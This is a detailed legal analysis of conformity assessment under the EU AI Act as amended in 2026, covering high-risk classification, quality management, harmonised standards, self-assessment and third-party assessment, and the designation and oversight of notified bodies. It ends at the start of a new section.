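# Conformity assessment, notified bodies and post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

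## High-risk systems, quality management and the CE marking

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, sets rules for general-purpose models, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or guides a surgical device. The provider of a high-risk system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. The provider must show that the system complies with the Act before releasing it, but in most cases does not need a public authority's approval. After release, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

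The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Before its main duties took effect, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

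Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The definition stands in Article 3(20), which readers can find in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. People often confuse the term with three others:

- Accreditation concerns the assessors. A national accreditation body attests that a testing or certification body is competent to do its work.
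- Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product or a management system meets some set of requirements. A company can buy one voluntarily, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but that certificate does not discharge the company's duties under the Act.
- Market surveillance is the work of public authorities, who check systems already on the market and can order corrections or withdrawal.

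A conformity assessment may involve an accredited body and may end in a certificate, but often the provider carries out the whole assessment alone, without a certificate.

The arrangement comes from EU product law. Since 1985, EU legislators have tended to write broad "essential requirements" for products and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. In 2008 they formalised this practice in the New Legislative Framework, which consists mainly of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, on accreditation and the CE marking, and Decision No 768/2008/EC, which sets out assessment procedures for legislators to choose from when drafting later laws. Laws on toys, lifts and medical devices work this way. The AI Act uses the same system, but compliance is harder to assess because its requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no established bench test for discrimination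 as there is for a lift cable.

### What makes a system high-risk

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use its provider intends for it.

The product route in Article 6(1) applies when an AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Section A of Annex I now lists eleven laws, on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B lists others, including those on aircraft and motor vehicles. Only a small part of the Act applies to products under Section B, and its requirements take effect through the sector's own rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to machinery law through delegated acts that apply by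 2 August 2028.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because of this exception, providers will have to argue about failure modes as well as stated purposes. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be covered. A product that needs outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the third-party condition.

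Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

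The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies, documents that judgement and registers the system. This is a weak point, since the provider has the most to gain from the exemption. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission had released a draft by mid-June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

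Once a system is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 set out what it must satisfy:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data governance: training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
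- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider writes a file, with the contents listed in Annex IV, before release and keeps it up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must log events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers, the organisations that use the system, must receive instructions that let them interpret its output and know its limits.
- Article 14, human oversight: the design must let people monitor the system, override it and stop it.
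- Article 15: the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### The quality management system

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk AI system itself. Article 17 requires its provider to run a documented quality management system with thirteen elements, which fall into five groups.

The first two elements of the quality management system are a strategy for regulatory compliance, which includes how the provider will handle later modifications, and a list of the technical specifications and standards it will apply. A provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must document how it will comply instead. Three more elements are procedures for design, for development and quality control, and for examination and validation before, during and after development. The system must also include data management, the Article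 9 risk management system, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The last four elements are communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping, resource management (including security of supply), and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff.

A company that sells three high-risk systems can run one quality management system but needs technical documentation for each. For a recruitment tool, the quality management system would contain the procedure for testing for bias, including who is responsible for the tests and how often they take place. The technical documentation would contain that tool's test results, design, performance metrics, known limits and the changes made to it. An assessment has to look at both because a good procedure can still produce a bad system.

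Under the amended Article 17(2), a provider implements the thirteen quality management elements in proportion to its size. The Digital Omnibus expressly extends this to small mid-caps, which are firms that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). Proportionality does not lower the level of protection that the system must reach.

Article 63 lets SMEs comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. Before the amendment, only microenterprises had this option. Small mid-caps and SMEs with partner or linked enterprises still do not have it. Under the EU's definition, an industrial company that holds a quarter of a start-up's capital is normally a partner enterprise, so a start-up could lose the option by accepting corporate investment. The Commission must specify in guidelines which elements can be simplified, but the amended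 article sets no deadline. SMEs and small mid-caps may also use a short form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies (the outside assessors that member states designate) must accept.

### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

The Act uses words such as "appropriate" that are too general for an engineer to test a system against, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, and a technical committee drafts it. For AI, the committee is JTC 21, run jointly by two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that some Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft, and that the Commission reviews the standard against the Act after publication. If the review is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official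 Journal.

Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity for systems that follow it. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and a market surveillance authority can still show that a particular system falls short. The Commission therefore slightly overstated the effect when it told the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are automatically deemed compliant with the corresponding law. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to demonstrate compliance by its own reasoning, which costs more and leaves more room for an authority to disagree. For biometric systems and some products, the availability of standards also affects whether the provider needs an outside assessor.

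EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to go through this process for the Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives requirements and guidance for establishing, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and applies to AI providers in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

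Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. Complying with it does not by itself show that any given system is accurate, secure or trained on suitable data.

Read strictly, Article 40(1) gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty that EN 18286 addresses. The presumption covers the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, whereas Article 17 is in Section 3. In its standardisation request, the European Commission likewise described the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15.

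The strict reading, which limits the presumption of conformity to Section 2, probably fails in practice. The Commission requested a quality management standard and then cited it, and the Digital Omnibus adds a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 together. The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption covers both sections, but they did not amend Article 40(1), which creates it.

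The Commission's original 2023 request covered ten subjects: quality management, risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. As of early December 2026, the quality management standard, EN 18286, appears to be the only one cited under the Act. One of the others, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), was on sale as a draft in July. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 under development, but the total overstates the committee's progress on the Act, because the major published documents include technical reports on background subjects and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

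The standards are late. A timeline in a Council of the European Union document gives the original deadline as April 2025 and the revised one as August 2026. At the time, the high-risk requirements were due to apply that same month, so even standards that met the revised deadline would have left providers no time to adopt them. The same document describes the work as highly complex and the first of its kind. That description is fair, because writing a test for robustness that covers both hiring software and border-control systems takes research as well as drafting.

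In addition to the complaints about speed, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness in how these standards are developed, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. The request matters because the committee is in effect deciding how much bias or error the law will tolerate.

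If standards are not ready, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules with a similar legal effect. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed clarifying when it may use this fallback across EU product law and cutting the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Four years would still be slow compared with how quickly AI systems change.

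### The declaration, the CE marking and registration

When the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act, lists any harmonised standards the provider relied on, and names the notified body if one took part. It must also state that it is issued under the provider's sole responsibility. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years. A product that falls under several EU laws needs only one declaration covering them all.

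Under Article 48, the provider places the CE marking on the system or, where that is impractical, on the packaging or accompanying documents. For a system supplied digitally, the provider may use a digital marking if users can easily reach it through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. If a notified body was responsible for the conformity assessment, its identification number follows the marking.

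Article 3(24) defines the CE marking as a marking "by which a provider indicates" that the system conforms. For a recruitment tool, the provider checks its own work under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, signs the declaration and applies the marking, and no outside review is required. When a notified body has taken part, the only difference in the marking is that body's identification number, which does not show how closely it examined the system. A hospital or employer that assumes a CE-marked system has been independently tested will often be wrong.

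The marking still has legal weight. By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, and a breach of the provider's obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for SMEs and small mid-caps, whichever is lower). A market surveillance authority can also act on a missing or wrongly applied marking without first proving that the system is dangerous. How much these powers deter providers from breaking the rules depends on how often authorities carry out checks.

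Before release, the provider of an Annex III system must register it in a partly public EU database and include a copy of the declaration of conformity. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead, and entries for law enforcement and migration systems go into a non-public section of the EU database. Systems that are high-risk only through the product route are not entered in the database.

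Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must register too, but under the Digital Omnibus they no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds or list the member states where they sell the system. Outsiders can therefore see which exemption a provider invoked but not its reasoning. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The amended Article 113 moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislators attributed the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, and on these dates at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties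 will begin even if the standards are not ready.

Article 111(2) largely exempts systems already on the market. The Act will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, and it also covers later units of the same design. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same tool to new customers in 2030 without a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

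The exemption for systems released before the deadline suits physical devices better than software that is updated every few weeks. An exempt system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment. Exempt systems never had an initial assessment, so there is no baseline for judging what was foreseen. Authorities will presumably have to ask instead whether the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The exemption also gives providers a perverse incentive to release before the deadline and then leave the design alone.

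The amended Article 113 defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most provider obligations. Its exceptions do not cover Articles 40 to 49 in Section 5, on standards, assessment, the marking and registration, or Articles 72 and 73 in Chapter IX, on monitoring and incident reports. Those articles have therefore formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026, although Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply yet. The older wording avoided this problem for Annex I products by deferring Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations", but the new wording drops that phrase.

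It seems that providers of systems listed in Annex III do not yet have to register them or report serious incidents, although a literal reader could argue that they do. Annex III has legal effect only through Article 6, and an assessment under Article 43 measures a system against requirements that are not yet in force. Article 111(2) also supports this view, because it exempts systems released before the high-risk rules start, which includes any system released today. However, the article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" as if there were only one, and the chapter has several, which complicates this last argument.

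Applying Section 5 early is useful to the Commission and to existing notified bodies. The Commission needs Article 40 to request standards. Existing notified bodies need Article 43(3), which lets some of them assess AI under their current product-law status and requires them to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The most sensible reading is that these provisions apply now and that providers' duties start only when Article 6 applies. A provider that voluntarily reports a serious incident in the meantime risks little. Applying a CE marking early for AI Act purposes is more doubtful, because Regulation 765/2008 permits the marking only on products for which EU legislation provides it.

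## Internal control and third-party assessment

Article 43 determines who checks a high-risk system before its release. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the provision online, although its third paragraph, on products, still has the wording from before the Digital Omnibus. The current routes are:

| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit or education | Annex VI (internal control) | The provider |
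| Biometric systems whose provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, plus checks on the AI | Usually a notified body |
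| Products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and now machinery | The sector's own procedure | Depends on the sector |

A company that sells hiring software cannot choose third-party assessment under Annex VII, even if its customers want it, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, created a list of codes for what a notified body may assess, and the only fields of use on it are products and biometrics.

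### The provider's own checks under Annex VI

Internal control takes up about a hundred words of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, makes plain. The provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements in Section 2.
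3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, for example, cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption because it profiles people. For the first internal control check, its provider could use EN 18286, the quality management standard, and confirm that staff follow the written procedures.

The second check is harder. Suppose the file shows that the tool shortlists 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women. The Act sets no limit on such a gap, and the Commission has not yet cited a standard on bias, so the provider has to decide for itself whether the result is acceptable (discrimination law applies separately). The third check should catch a mismatch between the file and the product, for example if engineers replaced the training data without updating the documentation.

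Annex VI does not require the people who check an AI system to be independent of those who built it, and nobody outside the company reads the technical documentation unless an authority asks for it.

### What a notified body does under Annex VII

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out a much longer procedure, which starts with two applications. The first concerns the quality management system. The provider submits its Article 17 documentation, a list of the AI systems it develops under that quality system and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and choose the most lenient. The notified body gives a reasoned decision, and the provider must tell the body about any planned change to the quality system or the list.

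The second application concerns the particular AI system that the provider wants to release. Here the notified body examines the technical documentation, and its access to the system widens in stages:

- Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through remote tools.
- It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
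- It gets access to the model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification and made a reasoned request.

The last condition protects trade secrets, but it also requires an assessor who suspects a problem inside the model to show first that testing it from the outside is insufficient.

The notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" if the system passes, and must give detailed reasons if it refuses one. A provider whose training data did not meet the requirements must retrain the system before applying again.

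After that, the notified body audits the provider periodically to check whether it still follows the approved quality system. It can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and can retest certified systems. Annex VII does not say how often audits must take place. Internal control has no equivalent to this surveillance.

Under Article 43(1), the provider of a remote face-recognition system that, for example, picks out banned spectators from a stadium's cameras may choose internal control instead of the longer procedure with a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in demonstrating compliance with Section 2. EN 18286 is now a cited harmonised standard. Could the provider apply it and skip the notified body?

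There is a textual argument that it could. Article 43(1) refers to "harmonised standards" without an explicit condition that they cover every requirement, whereas Article 43(3), the equivalent rule for products, includes that condition. EN 18286 also relates to one requirement in Section 2, because an Article 17 quality system must include the Article 9 risk management system.

The argument is weak, though. EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, which is in Section 3, and a provider can't use it to show that its system recognises faces accurately enough or resists attack. If a standard for company procedures were sufficient, the outside check on biometric systems would have become optional in October 2026, more than a year before it applied to anyone. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as one part of a broader suite. The Portail Qualité still lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency,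 human oversight and cybersecurity as under development, along with one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. As of December 2026, the stadium system would need a notified body.

This will change if the Commission cites the remaining standards or adopts common specifications. Under Article 43(1), a provider that applies them in full could then assess its own face-recognition system, even one sold to the police. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, but only if the provider follows Annex VII. Completing the standards would therefore reduce outside scrutiny of some of the most intrusive systems the Act allows.

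The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office generally responsible for any third-party assessment of a biometric system that is built on the provider's own general-purpose model or is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and charges the provider. Article 43(1) still lets providers choose any notified body, and the amendments do not explain how the two rules apply together.

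### Products that have their own safety law

The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes from I to III and generally requires assessment by a notified body from class IIa upwards. Software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke would fall in that range, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, and the notified body examines the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. For a class III device, that means either an assessment of the quality system and technical documentation, or an examination of the device type combined with verification of the finished product. The manufacturer can include the Article 17 procedures in the quality system it already runs under medical device law. It doesn't receive a separate AI Act certificate, because Article 43(3) leaves out the part of Annex VII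 that provides for one.

Some AI systems fall under both product law and Annex III. For example, software that prioritises emergency patients is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. Under the amended Article 43(3), these systems follow the product law's conformity assessment procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited for manufacturers.

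This route is difficult because legislators mostly chose these procedures before they had AI in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four staff at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, examines the consequences. Its table lists every assessment procedure on one axis and every product category on the other, and marks which procedures, alone or in combination, a manufacturer could use for each category.

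Most of the product laws draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H, from the 2008 decision behind the New Legislative Framework. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and in module C, which always accompanies B, the manufacturer ensures that later units match. Module G requires a check of each unit, and module H requires approval of the manufacturer's full quality system. Only the laws on lifts and cableways offer module H1, which is the closest to Annex VII.

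Jacobs and colleagues found that several modules, including B, C, F and G, do not require an audit of the quality system. They argue that this makes assessing a learning or opaque system inconclusive. A single examination cannot show how the company will respond when the system's behaviour changes, for instance when its outputs feed back into its data and gradually make it more biased. This argument applies well to software that changes, but less well to a fixed model in a device its maker rarely updates.

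The law has changed since the article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Digital Omnibus was published in the Official Journal. The article analysed the original Act and the Commission's proposal. The Commission had proposed adding an assessment of the quality system but deleting the checks on documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would merely reverse the problem, since a product under module H could then pass without anyone outside the company examining the AI.

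The European Parliament and Council kept both. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the Article 17 quality system. It also applies points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, on approval and surveillance, and the points on documentation, testing and access to data and models. The first finding no longer holds for products still in Section A that go to a notified body.

A machinery manufacturer that uses modules B and C could have to run a quality system without any outside audit of it, because Article 43 does not apply to products in Section B. The AI requirements that the Commission will add to the Machinery Regulation must reflect Section 2 and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, but Article 43 is not on that list. The Commission can also add these requirements only to the annex on health and safety, and the rules on choosing modules are elsewhere in the regulation. Until machinery law has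 its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act.

### Avoiding a third party by following standards

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. A toy manufacturer, for example, uses module A if it applies them and modules B and C if it does not. If the toy contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) lets the manufacturer skip the notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 does not meet that condition, so for now such a toy would need a notified body.

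Jacobs and colleagues concluded that, under the original rule, classification has to ignore the option of using standards. A product is high-risk only if the law covering it requires a third-party assessment. If a toy were not high-risk because its maker could avoid that assessment by following standards, the extra condition would never apply to anything. The amended text supports their conclusion, since classifying a product as high-risk now explicitly leaves the manufacturer's choice of procedure intact, including any option based on standards.

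The amendment also provides that manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure only because their product contains high-risk AI. Yet under the explicit condition on AI standards, a toymaker that has followed every toy standard but has no AI standards to follow must go to a notified body only because the toy contains high-risk AI. The better reading is that the condition prevails, since otherwise it would have no effect.

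It is unclear who assesses the quality system when a manufacturer validly avoids the notified body. Article 43(3) requires the assessment without exception, but the points of Annex VII it refers to describe the work of a notified body. Recital 20 states that high-risk AI should not automatically require a notified body. Presumably the manufacturer then has to assess its own quality system, as it would under Annex VI.

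The amendments do not address a more basic objection from Jacobs and colleagues. If a product law does not require third-party assessment, the AI inside the product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it makes the product more dangerous. According to recital 64 of the original Act, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, but the Act's classification rule still depends on those laws.

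Custom-made medical devices are the clearest case. Most are exempt from third-party assessment, including class III devices that are not implants, and class III can include software that informs life-or-death decisions. The devices remain subject to medical device law, but the requirements in Section 2 do not apply to AI in an exempt device unless it is also an Annex III use. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. They accept that tying AI risk to product risk is reasonable at first sight, but the exemption does not depend on whether the AI is safe. The Machinery Regulation avoids part of the problem by always requiring third-party assessment for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, but most of the other product laws have no such rule.

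### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using it. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with Section 2 or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

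Suppose the CV tool retrains every month on recruiters' decisions. At the first assessment, the provider documents the data the tool will learn from, the tests each new version must pass, and a limit of eight percentage points on the gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women. An update that raises the gap from six points to seven is within the plan, but the provider would probably need a new assessment to release one that raises it to eleven. Using the tool to select staff for redundancy would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment regardless of the test results.

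The rule is workable, but it gives providers a reason to write wide limits, and the Act doesn't say how wide they may be. The provider has to determine the changes to the system and its performance, so a statement that "the model will adapt to new data" should not be enough. Under Annex VII, the notified body that issued the certificate decides whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, while under internal control the provider decides whether a new assessment is needed.

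A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and has to carry out the assessment. The original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The legislators explained why they preferred self-assessment in recital 125 of the original Act. Existing certifiers have experience in product safety, but Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk, such as discrimination in hiring or wrongful refusal of benefits. The legislators therefore considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment at first and to make providers responsible for assessing their own systems, with an exception for biometrics.

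Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion also depends on a third, that providers will do the job better than inexperienced outsiders. Providers know their own systems better, but they also have a financial interest in passing them, and a software company has no obvious advantage over a certifier in judging fundamental rights. The biometrics exception weakens the argument further, since face recognition raises many of the same questions about discrimination and the legislators still assigned its assessment to notified bodies.

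Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the approach in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They pointed out that under the proposal nearly all providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would assess themselves, and that even the biometrics exception would lapse once standards existed. The adopted Act retains both features. They also argued that the real rule-making would move to standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and are hard for civil society groups to influence.

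In *The European Union's AI Act* (2024), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung object to the product-safety model itself. Whether an interference with someone's rights is justified depends on context and proportionality, which a provider cannot judge just by working through a technical file. This is a strong objection to treating internal control as proof that a system respects rights. It also applies to notified bodies, since they examine the same file against the same standards. Critics have also objected that notified bodies are private companies under contract to the providers they assess. Assessing hiring software under Annex VII would answer only some of the complaints, and it would add cost and delay.

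Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of Annex VII to the other Annex III uses without new legislation. It must take into account how well internal control has reduced risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both conditions favour keeping internal control, because it produces little outside evidence of its own failures, and certifiers have no commercial reason to learn to assess hiring or credit systems while the law does not require third-party assessment. The Commission's power runs until 1 August 2029 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the first renewal will come after about 20 months of experience with Annex III systems.

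## Notified bodies: designation, independence and capacity

Most notified bodies are private testing and certification companies. A member state checks each one, designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The rules are in Articles 28 to 39 and have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*.

### From accreditation to notification

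A Dutch testing company that wants to assess face-recognition systems under Annex VII would normally begin with accreditation from the Raad voor Accreditatie, the Dutch accreditation body. The preferred standard for this work is EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. It requires that whoever decides on a certificate took no part in the evaluation. A product standard is suitable because an Annex VII assessment ends in a certificate for a particular system. Companies that only audit management systems work to another standard, EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation to it would not show that they can judge a system's accuracy.

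Accreditation is optional under Article 29, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes. An applicant without a certificate can submit other documents to prove its competence.

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority. A company that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in the country where it is established, describing the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. The state may let its accreditation body assess and monitor these companies, but the people who decide whether to notify a company must not have assessed it. The authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the companies it designates.

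If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic tool. They then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other documents. The applicant may not act as a notified body until this period has passed without objection. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the member state and the applicant and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

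The Commission lists notified bodies in NANDO, its public database, with each body's identification number and permitted activities. A body has the same number under every EU law. The number beside a CE marking therefore doesn't prove that the body is competent in AI, and a careful buyer would look up its permitted activities.

### Independence and competence

*Article 31* of the EU AI Act sets the requirements that an applicant must meet. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, although the body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes liability.

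The ban on consultancy will probably cause the most difficulty, because certification companies often sell related services. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification group, advertises testing of clients' algorithms and datasets. Testing is compatible with the ban, but if the same company advised a client on how to rebalance its training data and then assessed the result, it would be judging its own advice.

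A notified body needs permanent access to enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It can subcontract tasks if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for them and needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. This will be expensive, because the engineers who best understand how face recognition fails tend to work for the companies that sell it.

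Under Article 32, an applicant that meets the relevant harmonised standards for assessors is presumed to satisfy Article 31 as far as those standards cover it. EN ISO/IEC 17065, from 2012, covers certification in general, so meeting it does not show that an applicant's staff can find bias in a training set. The notifying authority or accreditation body has to examine that separately. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the competences and designation procedure for notified bodies.

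### The scope of a designation

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to define the scope. According to recital 43 in the Official Journal of the European Union, there are three groups of codes: AIP codes for products, AIB codes for biometric systems, and AIH codes for the underlying technology. A body combines a code for the field with one for the technology:

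| System | Field | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for a stadium, trained on images | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |
| The same product built on a general-purpose model | AIB 0201 | AIH 0301, generative AI and general-purpose models |
| Software that infers callers' emotions from their voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signal and audio data |
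| Software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204 |

The Dutch applicant would need AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. To take clients whose systems use general-purpose models, it would also need AIH 0301, because the machine-learning codes expressly exclude such systems. If a provider rebuilds its product on a general-purpose model, its current assessor may therefore no longer be competent to assess it.

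The codes are broad. AIH 0204 covers both faces and brain scans, which is why the field code matters. AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI. It is hard to see how an assessor could demonstrate experience across a category meant to include future technologies. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and certificates

Notified bodies must report the certificates they issue, refuse or withdraw to their notifying authority, and give it providers' documentation on request. They must also tell one another about refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to start again with another body.

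When an authority has sufficient reason to doubt a notified body's compliance, it must investigate and let the body respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate. If it finds that a body does not meet the requirements, it first asks the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

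If the Dutch authority withdraws a notified body's designation because the body approved several systems without proper tests, the body must inform the affected providers within ten days. The authority must report to the Commission and the other member states within three months and require the body to suspend or withdraw the certificates it should not have issued.

The company's sound certificates stay valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and if another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them and completes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. That assessment may finish after the nine months have passed, but the national authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

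If the authority only suspends or restricts the designation, existing certificates can remain valid in two cases. The authority can either confirm within a month that the certificates pose no risk and set a timetable for fixing the problem, or confirm that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime. If the body can no longer oversee its existing certificates, the provider has three months to confirm that another body has temporarily taken over.

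The European Commission's *Article 44* also limits a certificate's validity to four years for Annex III systems, such as the stadium's, and five years for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can extend a certificate after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must give reasons for its decision, and providers must be able to appeal.

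### Bodies that already assess products

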